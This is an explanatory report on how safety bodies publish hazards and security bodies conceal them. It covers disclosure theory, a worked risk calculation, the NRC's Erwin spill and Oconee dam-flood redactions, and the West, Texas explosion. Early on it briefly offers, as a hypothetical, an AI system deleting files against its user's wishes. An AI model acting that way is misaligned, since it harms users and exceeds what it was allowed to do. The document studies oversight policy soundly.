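# Conflicts between safety disclosure and security secrecy in AI oversight

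## Why safety bodies publish hazards and security bodies conceal them

Governments and companies that test AI systems learn how those systems can cause harm. Publishing these findings lets people protect themselves, but it may also inform attackers. Bodies that exist to prevent accidents therefore tend to publish hazards, while those that exist to stop attacks tend to keep them secret. These practices conflict when both kinds of body oversee the same technology. Nuclear regulators, chemical safety officials and software companies faced this conflict before AI developers did.

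Safety here means protection against unintended harm, such as accidents, faults and AI systems acting outside their instructions. Security means protection against intentional harm, such as attack, theft, sabotage and misuse. The same flaw can be both a safety problem and a security problem. For example, an AI system that deletes files against its user's wishes is a safety problem, and it is also a security problem if an outsider can trigger the deletion on purpose.

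Hazard information is any account of how a system can cause harm, from a general warning ("this model sometimes deletes files") to the exact steps that produce the harm. Sharing it can create an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

### Levels of disclosure

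Whoever holds hazard information has more choices than silence and publication:

- The developer tells nobody outside the company.
- The developer makes a confidential report to a government body, which may not, or need not, pass it on to the public.
- A government classifies the information, which restricts it by law to officials with a security clearance and a need to know it.
- The holder shares it with trusted partners, such as selected companies or researchers, often on condition that they keep it to themselves.
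- The holder releases it to anyone.

A level on this list does not necessarily include the people at the level above it. A software company in a partner scheme may know about a flaw that its industry's regulator has never heard of. Classifying information can hide it from most of the government that classified it, including the safety agency.

The holder of a document can also give different readers different versions of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for audits of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full audit report, and outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version.

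### What publication does for safety

The most obvious reason to publish a hazard is that people who know about it can avoid it. A hospital that learns that a model misreads drug doses can stop using it for prescriptions. Publication also lets outsiders check the finding, and they may discover that the developer's tests missed something. A company that would ignore a private complaint has a reason to fix the problem once its customers know about it.

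Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made a broad version of this case to California's governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argued that openness helps consumers and policymakers make better-informed decisions and makes companies easier to hold to account. They also recommended a system for reporting harm from models already in use and a review of regulators' existing powers to find gaps.

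Publication has limits even for safety. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders mostly see what companies choose to release, and cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Many important details are also legitimately confidential or mean little without expert interpretation. They propose giving independent auditors access to non-public information, so that the public gets a conclusion it can trust without seeing the evidence.

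### What concealment does for security

Security bodies conceal hazards to keep methods from attackers, but Bostrom's categories show that they may need to conceal more than methods. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea. For example, a capable state that learns a fission bomb is possible knows that trying to build one is worth the effort. An attention hazard arises when someone points to facts that are already public. Attackers have countless ways to do harm and must search for a good one, so a careful official study of the worst weaknesses saves them much of the search. Deleting the technical appendix from such a study addresses the data hazard but not the idea or attention hazards.

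Suppression can also attract the interest it was meant to prevent. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing about it, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater.

Whether concealment works depends heavily on how the attacker operates. The legal scholar Peter Swire began with two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere, the wartime "loose lips sink ships" and the programmers' "no security through obscurity". *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Disclosing the location of a minefield helps attackers a great deal, and the army that laid the mines has little to learn from the public,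 so secrecy is better. Disclosure is better for the code of widely used software, because attackers can study the product anyway and thousands of users need to know that it has a flaw. Where disclosure would help both sides a lot, Swire speaks of information sharing, which means telling the defenders and few others. Where it would help neither side much, the information may as well be public.

Secrecy protects mines better than software largely because attackers can try software repeatedly. A hidden defence works best against the first attack. If attackers can easily probe it again and again, as they can with a firewall or an encryption method, they learn what was hidden. An AI model that anyone can query online is much more like a firewall than a minefield. A classified test result about that model is different, because outsiders can't probe the files where it is kept.

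### Does publishing AI research help attackers or defenders?

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Other researchers soon published similar models, and two master's students at Brown University built and released their own copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Drawing on arguments from computer security, they said that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy would protect nobody.

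Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments hold only under certain conditions. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Attackers gain most when they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. The benefit to defenders depends on whether a fix exists, what it costs, and whether it reaches everyone who needs it.

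Software flaws meet the conditions well, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and computers install it over the internet. Locks do not meet them well. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, building by building. The details of uranium enrichment meet the conditions least, since a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

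Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much AI misuse is more like a flaw in physical locks than a flaw in software, because it is hard to fix. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would help misuse more than it would help prevent it. But AI hazards vary a lot. If an AI model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can patch it like any other flaw, so the arguments for disclosing software flaws still apply.

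Their analysis mostly leaves out accidents. In a short appendix, they note that accidents, unlike attacks, come from a defect in the technology itself, so the developer may be able to repair it before anyone publishes. That makes a short delay reasonable on safety grounds too, although the delay does little for people who are already using the product and do not know they should stop.

### A worked example

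Accidents and attacks belong in the same sum. Publication is worth it when

(fall in accident risk × harm of an accident) > (rise in attack risk × harm of an attack).

In an example with invented numbers, a hazard would do 100 units of harm if it caused an accident and 200 if someone used it in an attack. While the hazard stays secret, the yearly risk is 2% for an accident and 0.1% for an attack. Publication cuts the accident risk to 1%, because people take care, and raises the attack risk to 0.4%, because some attackers learn of the hazard. Expected harm from accidents falls by 1% of 100, or 1.0 units a year, and expected harm from attacks rises by 0.3% of 200, or 0.6, so publishing is better. If the attackers were more capable and publication raised the attack risk to 0.8%, expected harm from attacks would rise by 0.7% of 200, or 1.4, and concealment would be better. The two options are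 equal when publication raises the attack risk to 0.6%.

| Choice (all numbers invented) | Accident risk | Attack risk | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal | 2% | 0.1% | 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 |
| Publish, weaker attackers | 1% | 0.4% | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 |
| Publish, stronger attackers | 1% | 0.8% | 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6 |
| Publish a warning without the method | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 |

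An agency that answers only for accidents will publish every hazard, even if the risk of attack rose to 5%, because publication always lowers the risk of accidents. An agency that answers only for attacks will conceal a hazard whenever publication raises the risk of attack. Both can be honest and assess their own risk correctly. Better estimates will not bring them to agree, because each ignores the risk that might change its mind. They agree only where publication lowers both risks, as it often does with a software flaw that has a patch.

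Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous*, describe security bodies' preference for secrecy in counterterrorism. Policy makers deciding whether to release information that terrorists might use typically concluded that sharing it was dangerous. Shapiro and Siegel called that answer incomplete because it ignores how likely the terrorists are to know the information already and whether openness would lead someone to find and fix the weakness.

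In the last row of the table, partial disclosure does better than both concealment and full publication. A warning that tells users what to avoid, without telling attackers how to cause it, can keep most of the benefit of publishing and avoid most of the added attack risk. Shevlane and Dafoe say the holder of the information can vary how much to release, to whom, and when. But partial disclosure can also be the worst option. If the warning is too vague to act on, the accident risk might fall only to 1.9%, and if it still points attackers in the right direction, the attack risk might rise to 0.3%. The total would then be 2.5, worse than saying nothing.

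Real agencies do not have these percentages. They can at least estimate accident rates from records of past accidents. Serious attacks are rare and potential attackers adapt, so the figures in the attack column are often guesses by the body with the strongest reason to overestimate them.

### Do officials classify too much?

Considerable testimony supports the view that security bodies conceal more than they need to. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-57*, experts inside and outside government estimate that 50 to 90 percent of classified material could be public without compromising national security, and the classification system costs more than $18 billion a year. Goitein (2023), in testimony to a Senate committee, listed official reviews that had found needless secrecy over the decades. The review most relevant to technical hazards came from a 1970 Defense Department task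 force under the physicist Frederick Seitz, which reported that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could profitably fall by perhaps as much as 90 percent.

Officials may also classify documents for reasons other than security. The National Security Archive (2005), a group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, quoted Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case against publication of the Pentagon Papers. Griswold wrote in 1989 that classifiers worry mainly about "governmental embarrassment of one sort or another". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists other causes. Classifying a document is easy, officials fear the consequences of failing to protect a secret, and hardly anyone is held accountable for classifying a document unnecessarily. The reasoning in the worked example applies here too, with an official's career at stake instead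 of the agency's mission.

The amount of excess secrecy is much less certain than its existence. In 2016 Blanton, also of the National Security Archive, described the estimates given to a commission on secrecy under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Insiders who ran the classification system put the excess at 5 to 10 percent, while Rodney McDaniel, a senior national security official under President Reagan, put it at 90 percent. Estimates this far apart are impressions rather than measurements. Blanton, who has read millions of pages of historical records, agrees with McDaniel about those records. But the government had agreed to release those pages, so they are the least likely to have needed protection. Griswold made an exception for the details of weapons systems, which would cover some AI hazards.

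Defenders of secrecy have a stronger reply: outsiders cannot see the attacks that secrecy has prevented, and an official who could prove that a secret stopped one might have to reveal the secret to do it. This is a fair point and should lower confidence in the 90 percent figure. It cannot settle the matter, because an official hiding a blunder could make the same argument. The accidents that a published warning would have prevented are also hard to see, and the officials who withheld the warning are badly placed to count them. A reviewer with access to the secrets and no stake in keeping them would help.

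### How divided responsibility leaves gaps

If each agency does half the sum, someone has to add the halves together. Legislatures often leave that job to nobody in particular.

In *Designing Agencies* (2011), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen separates two choices that legislatures make when they assign authority. A legislature can give a task to one agency or to several, and it can cover all of a problem or only part of it. Two agencies with authority over the same matter have overlapping jurisdiction. When no agency has authority over a matter, Gersen calls it underlap. He adds that it is often unclear whether one agency, two or none may act.

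Overlap between agencies can be useful. If one inspector misses a fault on an oil rig, another may catch it. Agencies that compete may also work harder, and an interest group will find it harder to win over two regulators than one. But overlap can also leave work undone. Where superiors see only the joint result, each agency has a reason to leave the work to the other, and the public cannot easily tell afterwards which of them failed. Agencies do not always seek more authority, either. Gersen recalls that the US Environmental Protection Agency once insisted that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases.

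In American food regulation, the split between safety and security is part of a wider fragmentation of authority. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, counted fifteen federal agencies involved. The Food and Drug Administration set safety standards for most foods, and the Department of Agriculture set them for meat and poultry. The Department of Homeland Security was responsible for food "security", meaning surveillance, vulnerability assessments and response planning. Congress's auditors concluded in 2008 that inconsistent oversight and poor coordination added to the risk. Freeman and Rossi warn that systemic risks can grow when authority is badly fragmented and no agency is responsible for the whole system.

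Freeman and Rossi do not think that merging agencies would solve every such problem, since specialised bodies bring different expertise. They prefer coordination through duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules, or direction from the White House. Secrecy makes these tools especially hard to use. An agency can hardly consult another about a hazard it is not allowed to describe. And if a safety body needs a security body's agreement before it publishes, the arrangement becomes what they call a concurrence requirement, under which any participant can block the outcome.

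An oversight gap is a hazard that no single body both knows about and is responsible for. It can exist even when the law has assigned every duty and someone in government knows every fact, because the body with the duty may not be the one with the information. AI oversight is prone to such gaps. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, assess what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards hold, often before release. Both had "safety" in their names until 2025. Neither can regulate the models it tests. If CAISI or AISI finds a serious hazard, protection depends on what the developer chooses to do and on whether the finding reaches a body with the power to require action.

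### Questions to put to each case

Assessing a refusal to disclose a hazard requires establishing who knew about the hazard, at which level of disclosure, and who was refused the information despite asking for it or plainly needing it. The holder's reason for refusing matters a great deal, because a specific fear of attack deserves more respect than a general rule, a commercial secret or no stated reason. The hardest thing to establish is what went unmonitored as a result. A refusal does not prove there was a gap, since another body may have had both the information and the duty to act on it.

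## Nuclear safety findings withheld on security grounds in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants in the United States and is responsible for protecting them against both accidents and attacks. Because it has both duties, it should make better decisions about what to publish than an agency with only one. Two disputes test that expectation. The NRC kept a uranium spill in Tennessee from the public for more than a year, and it blacked out findings about reactors downstream of large dams.

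### What the NRC withheld after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC changed its rules to stop the public from seeing sensitive documents that plant owners submitted. *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* (2015), an annual review by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the agency, reports that the NRC withheld virtually everything owners sent it about fire protection and emergency planning. The documents included requests for exemptions from safety rules, and the NRC approved many of these requests. No owner had asked for secrecy. When the NRC eventually released the documents, after repeated Freedom of Information Act requests, it removed only personal details.

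This is better evidence of needless secrecy than the rough percentages former officials give for the whole government, because it compares what the NRC withheld with what it thought it had to withhold when it looked again. But it covers only documents that somebody knew to ask for.

In the middle of that decade, the NRC also began removing material about floods caused by dam failures, according to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which later sued the agency for the records.

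The most sweeping rule dates from August 2004 and covered two factories, Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, and BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia. Both make fuel for the US Navy's reactors from highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium spill hidden from public because of NRC policy* traces the rule to the discovery that the NRC's website contained protected information about the Navy's programme. The NRC responded by withholding every document about either company. CBS News reported that it marked more than 1,740 papers from its public archive, and the policy itself, "Official Use Only", a label that keeps documents from the public without classifying them. Because the rule applied to documents regardless of their contents, it hid the factories' safety records as well as information about their Navy work.

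### The Erwin uranium spill

On 6 March 2006, a supervisor at the Erwin factory saw yellow liquid dribbling under a door into a hallway. Workers had earlier noticed yellow liquid in a glove box, a sealed container with built-in gloves for handling dangerous materials, but managers had decided it was ordinary uranium. The liquid was highly enriched uranium from surplus weapons stock that the factory was diluting for civilian use, according to a *New York Times* report reposted as Three Mile Island Alert's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant*. The Center for Effective Government's *NRC to Release Documents on Spill* reports that about nine gallons (34 litres) leaked and that the liquid pooled near an elevator shaft.

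The shaft was a hazard because the spilled liquid could have collected at the bottom in a deep pool. If enough highly enriched uranium solution collects in a compact volume, a nuclear chain reaction can start without any trigger. The burst of radiation can kill people nearby, although the solution would not explode like a bomb. A shallow puddle loses too many neutrons through its surface to keep a reaction going. No chain reaction occurred. Facing South's *More revelations about Nuclear Fuel Services Inc* (2007) quotes the judgement that it was "only a matter of luck" that the spill was not more serious. Outsiders could not work out how close the spill came to a chain reaction because, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, the concentration of the liquid was unclear.

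The factory stayed shut for seven months. The NRC investigated and then changed the company's licence, which gave the public 20 days to request a hearing. Nobody requested one because the notice of this right was stamped for official use only, according to *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (Physics Today, 2007).

The spill became public because a separate law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to report the year's most serious events to Congress, and this was one of only three in 2006. Reporters noticed the entry, and the story appeared in early May 2007, fourteen months after the leak. On 22 June the commissioners told their staff to reconsider the criteria for secrecy at the two factories. In July the agency published its order against the company, along with a redacted transcript of a closed meeting about the factory's safety record. It also opened a new 20-day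 period for requesting a hearing. In *NRC Releases Documents Concerning NFS Uranium Spill* (2007), the agency acknowledged that the order identified no current security issues, so by its own description there was little security reason to withhold it.

In September 2007 the NRC reversed the policy. The secrecy had covered about 1,900 documents and 45 licence amendments, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007). Staff then had to review the documents one at a time, which was expected to take until at least May 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC to release documents*.

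The NRC knew about the hazard and used its power to act, so the spill did not create an oversight gap. The factory's neighbours lost out, because they could not question how the NRC had acted or whether its new licence terms were strict enough.

### Reactors below the Jocassee Dam

The three reactors of the Oconee Nuclear Station in South Carolina stand about 11 miles downstream of the Jocassee Dam. If the dam failed, the flood could cut off the plant's electricity, including its backup supply. Reactors need cooling even after they shut down, so without power their fuel can overheat and melt. A tsunami caused this sequence at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011.

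Duke Energy, which runs the Oconee nuclear plant, had known since 1993 that a dam failure could put 12 to 16 feet of water around a building that houses emergency shutdown equipment. The wall around that building was five feet high. Lawrence Criscione, a risk engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, pointed out in correspondence released by the agency that a public inspection report had contained these facts since 2006.

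The NRC estimated that a large rock-fill dam like Jocassee has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of failing in any given year, according to HuffPost, or roughly 1 in 180 over 20 years. Duke had used a much lower figure, but by 2005 NRC staff had found that the data did not support it. Nearly three dozen plants had relied on Duke's method to estimate their own risk. In June 2010 the NRC sent Duke a letter requiring more than a dozen protective measures. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, later recounted that the NRC did not make the letter public.

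Other plants also lie below dams. In July 2011, Perkins, Bensi and two other NRC engineers concluded in *Screening Analysis Report for the Proposed Generic Issue on Flooding* that the problem deserved a full investigation across the industry. Starting from a list of 20 sites, they found that a dam failure could disable a plant's essential safety systems and that the risk to the public was larger than expected. The NRC published a heavily redacted version of the report in March 2012.

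Some of the redactions have a plausible security purpose. For the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, the public version gives the exact water levels at which a river flood would cut off outside power and then disable all normal equipment. It also includes the finding that a dam failure could overtop every barrier there, but the NRC blacked out the details of that flood. An attacker might try to breach a dam but could not cause a record river flood. But the NRC also blacked out the 1 in 3,600 figure for the odds that a dam will fail by itself, which is no use to an attacker and which people living near the plant have good reason to want.

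In a foreword, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that the study had found no immediate safety concern, because it had found no plant that failed to meet its current licence terms. The foreword also said that the study did not address whether those terms were adequate, so the finding did not show that plants meeting them were safe.

### The engineers' complaints and the NRC's reasons

On 14 September 2012 Richard Perkins, the study's lead author, complained to the NRC's inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside the agency. In *Flooding Nuclear Power Plants Close to Dams*, Perkins (2012) alleged that staff had deliberately mislabelled safety information as security information. He wrote that the redacted passages were general descriptions or concerned only safety, and that the NRC might be hiding them "because it will embarrass the agency". According to Perkins, the passages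 showed that the NRC had long known about the problem and had not properly acted on it.

Four days later, Criscione (2012) sent the NRC's chairman a letter, *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station*, and copied in congressional staff. He argued that safety and security problems need different remedies, since a flood wall protects a plant if the dam fails by accident, while guards protect the dam from saboteurs. If the dam was a target, he argued, the government should have protected it within months of learning of the danger in 2006. Withholding the flood findings for six years had protected neither the plant from a flood nor the dam from sabotage. Criscione admitted that he had not worked on Oconee and might have missed relevant documents.

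HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims* (2012) reported several legal grounds the NRC gave for its redactions, including commercial confidentiality and the risk that disclosure could endanger someone's life or physical safety. The agency also said it had coordinated the redactions with the Department of Homeland Security, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates many private dams. An unnamed NRC engineer disputed part of this, telling HuffPost that Homeland Security had agreed to release the whole report. According to The Hill's *Nuclear engineer accuses regulators of safety cover-up*, the NRC's spokesman said, "We cannot discuss the reasons for the redactions."

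That refusal makes the NRC's case hard to judge. Danger to life is a serious reason to withhold information, but the NRC applied it very widely. According to the lawsuit that PEER (2013) then filed, the NRC cited this reason for every redaction in seven documents it gave PEER in June 2013.

### What the investigations and later releases established

The inspector general's office did not resolve the central complaint, that the NRC had improperly withheld information. According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Regulatory Crusader* (2017), it investigated whether Criscione had improperly released the information instead. By his account, investigators told Criscione to resign or face referral to the Justice Department. When he stayed, they referred him, but prosecutors declined the case on the ground that he had committed no federal offence. Lochbaum's organisation had campaigned on the issue, but the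 Justice Department's response, which the organisation obtained through a records request, supports his account of how the case ended.

Criscione later asked for any studies of the dam's security that the inspector general had reviewed. The office found no such records, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. Another agency may have done a study, but nothing in the reply indicates that the investigators used one to check the security argument.

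PEER's lawsuit also produced an NRC memo from July 2010, eight months before Fukushima. In it, the NRC rated six reactors as highly vulnerable to flooding from dam failures, as PEER's *Six Reactors Highly Vulnerable to Dam-Induced Inundation* reported.

The NRC investigated and cleared itself after Criscione alleged that Oconee and 18 other stations lacked proper flood protection. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2017), which handles federal whistleblower complaints, had asked for the investigation. The NRC replied that the risks were very small and that every site was taking measures against them. The Office of Special Counsel called these findings reasonable but said Criscione and other experts had raised serious concerns about them. The NRC had declined to interview four employees Criscione suggested. In 2020 its inspector general's office paid him $15,000 to settle his claim of retaliation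 while denying wrongdoing, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Reaches Settlement with Nuclear Regulatory Commission OIG in Whistleblower Retaliation Case* (2020).

Duke eventually strengthened the plant. It built or improved flood walls and moved some power lines and equipment, and in June 2016 the NRC judged the work adequate, as Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Agrees Modifications to South Carolina Nuclear Plant Adequate If Dam Fails* (2016) reported. An NRC regional head said the years of delay were needed to get the best analysis, according to WGOG's *Flood protection improvements at Oconee Nuclear*. The evidence that secrecy caused the delay is weak. Criscione's 2012 letter shows that the NRC had already moved the deadline from November 2011 to 2016, and Duke finished in 2016. Publicity apparently did not speed up the work, but it came too late to show whether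 earlier publicity might have.

Lochbaum wrote in 2017 that the information Criscione wanted released was finally public. In autumn 2024, however, NRC staff marked older flood records as possible critical infrastructure information and replaced them with redacted copies. The public copy of Criscione's email no longer shows how soon he said the reactors would melt down after a dam failure. The redactions offer little protection against an attacker who saved the earlier records, and Lochbaum's article still gives the flood heights.

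### What the IAEA recommends

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, had considered this kind of conflict before the dispute over the flood study began. Its expert safety group published its advice in 2010 as *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24). The general rule is to share most safety information openly, so that plants can learn from each other's accidents, and to keep most security information confidential.

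The group allowed two exceptions. Operators may need to reveal some general security information to keep the public adequately informed, and they may need to withhold safety information that reveals a weakness terrorists could exploit. The group's example of the second was a probabilistic safety analysis, which traces the chains of failures that could release radiation and estimates how likely they are. An attacker could use such an analysis to choose which chain to set off.

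The 2004 secrecy rule clearly failed the INSAG-24 standard, because it withheld safety records whether or not they revealed a weakness. The Oconee redactions are harder to judge. Criscione objected that the withheld documents never mentioned terrorism, but a document can help a saboteur without mentioning sabotage. INSAG-24 supports some of the redactions, because the way a dam failure could lead to a meltdown is similar to the example it gives. It offers much less support for withholding the probability of an accidental dam failure.

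When safety and security conflict over access to buildings, such as when a security barrier would slow down firefighters, INSAG-24 recommends whichever solution minimises the overall risk to the public. The same test would suit documents, but the report does not say who should decide about a disputed document, how long a hazard may stay secret while the owner fixes it, or where an engineer who disagrees can appeal. Those were the main points in dispute at Oconee.

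### Does a single regulator remove the conflict?

INSAG-24 notes that many countries give safety and security to one regulator, which helps keep the two sets of rules compatible. Where the regulators are separate, it calls for a formal way to consult and coordinate. The NRC's record shows an advantage of having a single regulator. Its safety staff knew about both hazards and had the authority to act, which they did at both plants, although slowly at Oconee. If safety and security had been split between two agencies, the one that knew about the hazards might have lacked that authority.

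The conflict continued inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In May 2011, two months before the flood study was finished, the agency's risk analysts drafted a memo to its security division about how to handle the findings. The discussion took place within one agency, and the public saw only the redacted findings. Two separate agencies might have argued over the study in front of Congress. The NRC also had an interest apart from its duties to disclose safety risks and protect security, because the study documented the agency's own delay. Perkins suspected that embarrassment drove the redactions, though nobody has proved it. But the officials who decided what to publish worked for the agency that publication would embarrass, and so did the inspector general who received his complaint.

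Most of the important disclosures depended on people or rules outside the NRC's control. The Erwin spill became public because the law required a report to Congress, and much of the Oconee material came out through a lawsuit and a letter to congressional staff.

The NRC also shared authority with other agencies. The Energy Department's naval reactors office had a role at the Erwin factory, and FERC has a say over information about dams. In 2024, environmental groups challenged Duke's application to extend Oconee's licence, and the NRC published redacted papers from the case. A whistleblower group asked for the full versions. In its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* of December 2024, the NRC explained that FERC had designated the missing passages as critical infrastructure information. The law requires the NRC to withhold information that FERC has designated this way,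 even if the NRC's own safety staff think the public should know.

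## Chemical plant accident plans and the explosion in West, Texas

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is responsible for both safety and security at civilian nuclear plants, but the United States splits these duties for chemical plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tries to prevent releases that would harm people outside the plant, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers. From 2007 to 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also regulated plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. In the late 1990s, the EPA and security officials clashed over whether to publish estimates of the worst accident that could happen at each plant. In 2013, a fertiliser warehouse in West, Texas, exploded. All three agencies had some authority over the site, but none of them was monitoring the chemical that exploded.

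### Estimating a plant's worst accident

After a series of major chemical accidents, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 and told the EPA and OSHA to write rules to prevent more of them. Plants had to comply with the EPA's rule, the Risk Management Program, by 1999. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the program covers sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance. For anhydrous ammonia, a fertiliser that plants store as a liquid under pressure, the threshold is 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes).

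A covered plant must send the EPA a plan and update it at least every five years. The plan lists the plant's recent accidents and explains how the company prevents releases and would respond to one. It also estimates the off-site harm from a worst-case release and from a less extreme one. Each estimate gives the chemical, the quantity released, how far the danger would spread and what lies within that distance, including how many people live there.

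### The dispute over putting the estimates online

The EPA had intended to put the plans on the internet, including their worst-case estimates. The FBI, other security agencies and the chemical industry objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for the plants where a release would reach the most people. The security agencies feared that attackers would choose targets by comparing plants, even though the estimates did not explain how to break open a tank. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

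In August 1999 Congress restricted access to the estimates through the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) and ordered two studies. The Department of Justice (2000) assessed how much posting the estimates online would raise the risk of terrorism and other crime, and the other study examined how far public access would help prevent accidents. According to a summary of the resulting rule, the EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), the studies found that an online database would increase the risk of deliberate releases, and that one successful attack could do more harm than many accidents. They also found that public access would give companies a reason to make accidents less likely.

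The president assigned the EPA and the Justice Department to write one rule together, so they had to weigh these findings against each other.

Residents and firefighters had the most to gain from access. Residents who know that a release could reach their child's school can press the company to store less of the chemical or the town to plan an evacuation. Firefighters need to know what a burning building contains before they decide whether to approach it. Neither group needs to rank every plant in the country, so a rule could give them details about nearby plants without giving attackers a national list of targets.

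### Reading rooms and handwritten notes

The August 2000 rule was based on that difference. Anyone who showed government photo identification at a federal reading room could read the estimates for up to ten plants a month, anywhere in the country. People who proved where they lived or worked could also read the estimates for every plant in their local planning district, and for plants outside it whose releases could reach it. Visitors could take notes by hand but could not copy or remove the pages. The EPA says there are 55 reading rooms, about one per state.

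Most of the rest of each plan went online, without the details most useful for choosing a target. People could also submit an address and learn whether it might lie in any plant's danger zone, but they had to ask an official which plant. Local officials could show residents the estimates for nearby plants and pass on the figures in another form, but could not distribute the original pages. Companies could publish their own estimates, and some did.

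These limits suited the threat fairly well. Ten plants a month is plenty for a worried neighbour, but one person who wanted to compare 1,000 plants would need more than eight years. A group could divide the work, but each member would have to show identification. The rule did much less against an attacker who had already chosen a plant, since one visit would be enough.

This protection made the accident plans slow and difficult for residents to consult. Some reading rooms required an appointment at least three days ahead, and for many people the nearest room was far away. Visitors left with handwritten notes, which are less persuasive at a town meeting than the company's own pages. The address search took much less effort, but its warning did not name the plant or the chemical.

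### The explosion

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which sold and blended fertiliser for farmers. Volunteer firefighters from several departments responded. About 20 minutes after the first report, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded.

Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser and an ingredient in explosives. It can detonate when a fire heats it and burning material contaminates it. The company kept it in wooden bins inside a wooden building without sprinklers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, concluded that soot, molten asphalt from the roof and melted plastic had probably mixed with the top of the pile.

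The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. It damaged more than 150 off-site buildings, including an apartment block where two of the victims were fatally injured, a 145-bed nursing home, and an intermediate school 552 feet away, where pupils had left for the day. Insured losses came to about $230 million, and the company had $1 million of insurance.

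When the Board reported in January 2016, investigators were still considering faulty wiring, a short circuit in a golf cart and arson as possible causes of the fire. That May, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that someone had set it deliberately, but named no culprit. Sprinklers, fireproof bins and an early evacuation would have helped the firefighters whether the cause was an accident, which is a safety problem, or arson, which is a security problem.

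### What each agency knew about the ammonium nitrate

| Body | Its responsibility | What it knew before the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | Preventing releases of listed chemicals | The company's plan covered its ammonia but not its ammonium nitrate |
| OSHA | Worker safety, including storage of ammonium nitrate | Last inspected the site in 1985 |
| DHS | Security at high-risk chemical plants | Unaware, because the company had filed no form |
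| State health department, county planners and local fire department | Planning for emergencies | Had the quantity, but only from the company's 2012 form |

The EPA had considered adding substances such as ammonium nitrate to its list in the early 1990s. It put off the decision because it lacked a sound way to estimate how far the harm from an explosion would reach. It listed high explosives in 1994 but removed them in 1998 to settle a challenge from their manufacturers. In 2002 the Chemical Safety Board urged the EPA to cover chemicals that can react violently, but the EPA had not done so by 2013. The company therefore gave the EPA a plan for its ammonia but none for its ammonium nitrate, although it had up to 120,000 pounds of the nitrate on site when the fire broke out.

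OSHA had a rule on storing ammonium nitrate that applied to the site, but the Board found that the company's staff knew little about it. OSHA issued 19 citations under the rule between 1974 and 1999, and the Board found no more before the explosion. Afterwards, OSHA cited the company for nine serious violations of the rule, including poor ventilation and a lack of fire-resistant construction. A second, stricter OSHA rule requires companies to analyse dangerous processes. Ammonium nitrate met the agency's own test for that rule, but OSHA mistakenly left it off the list of covered chemicals.

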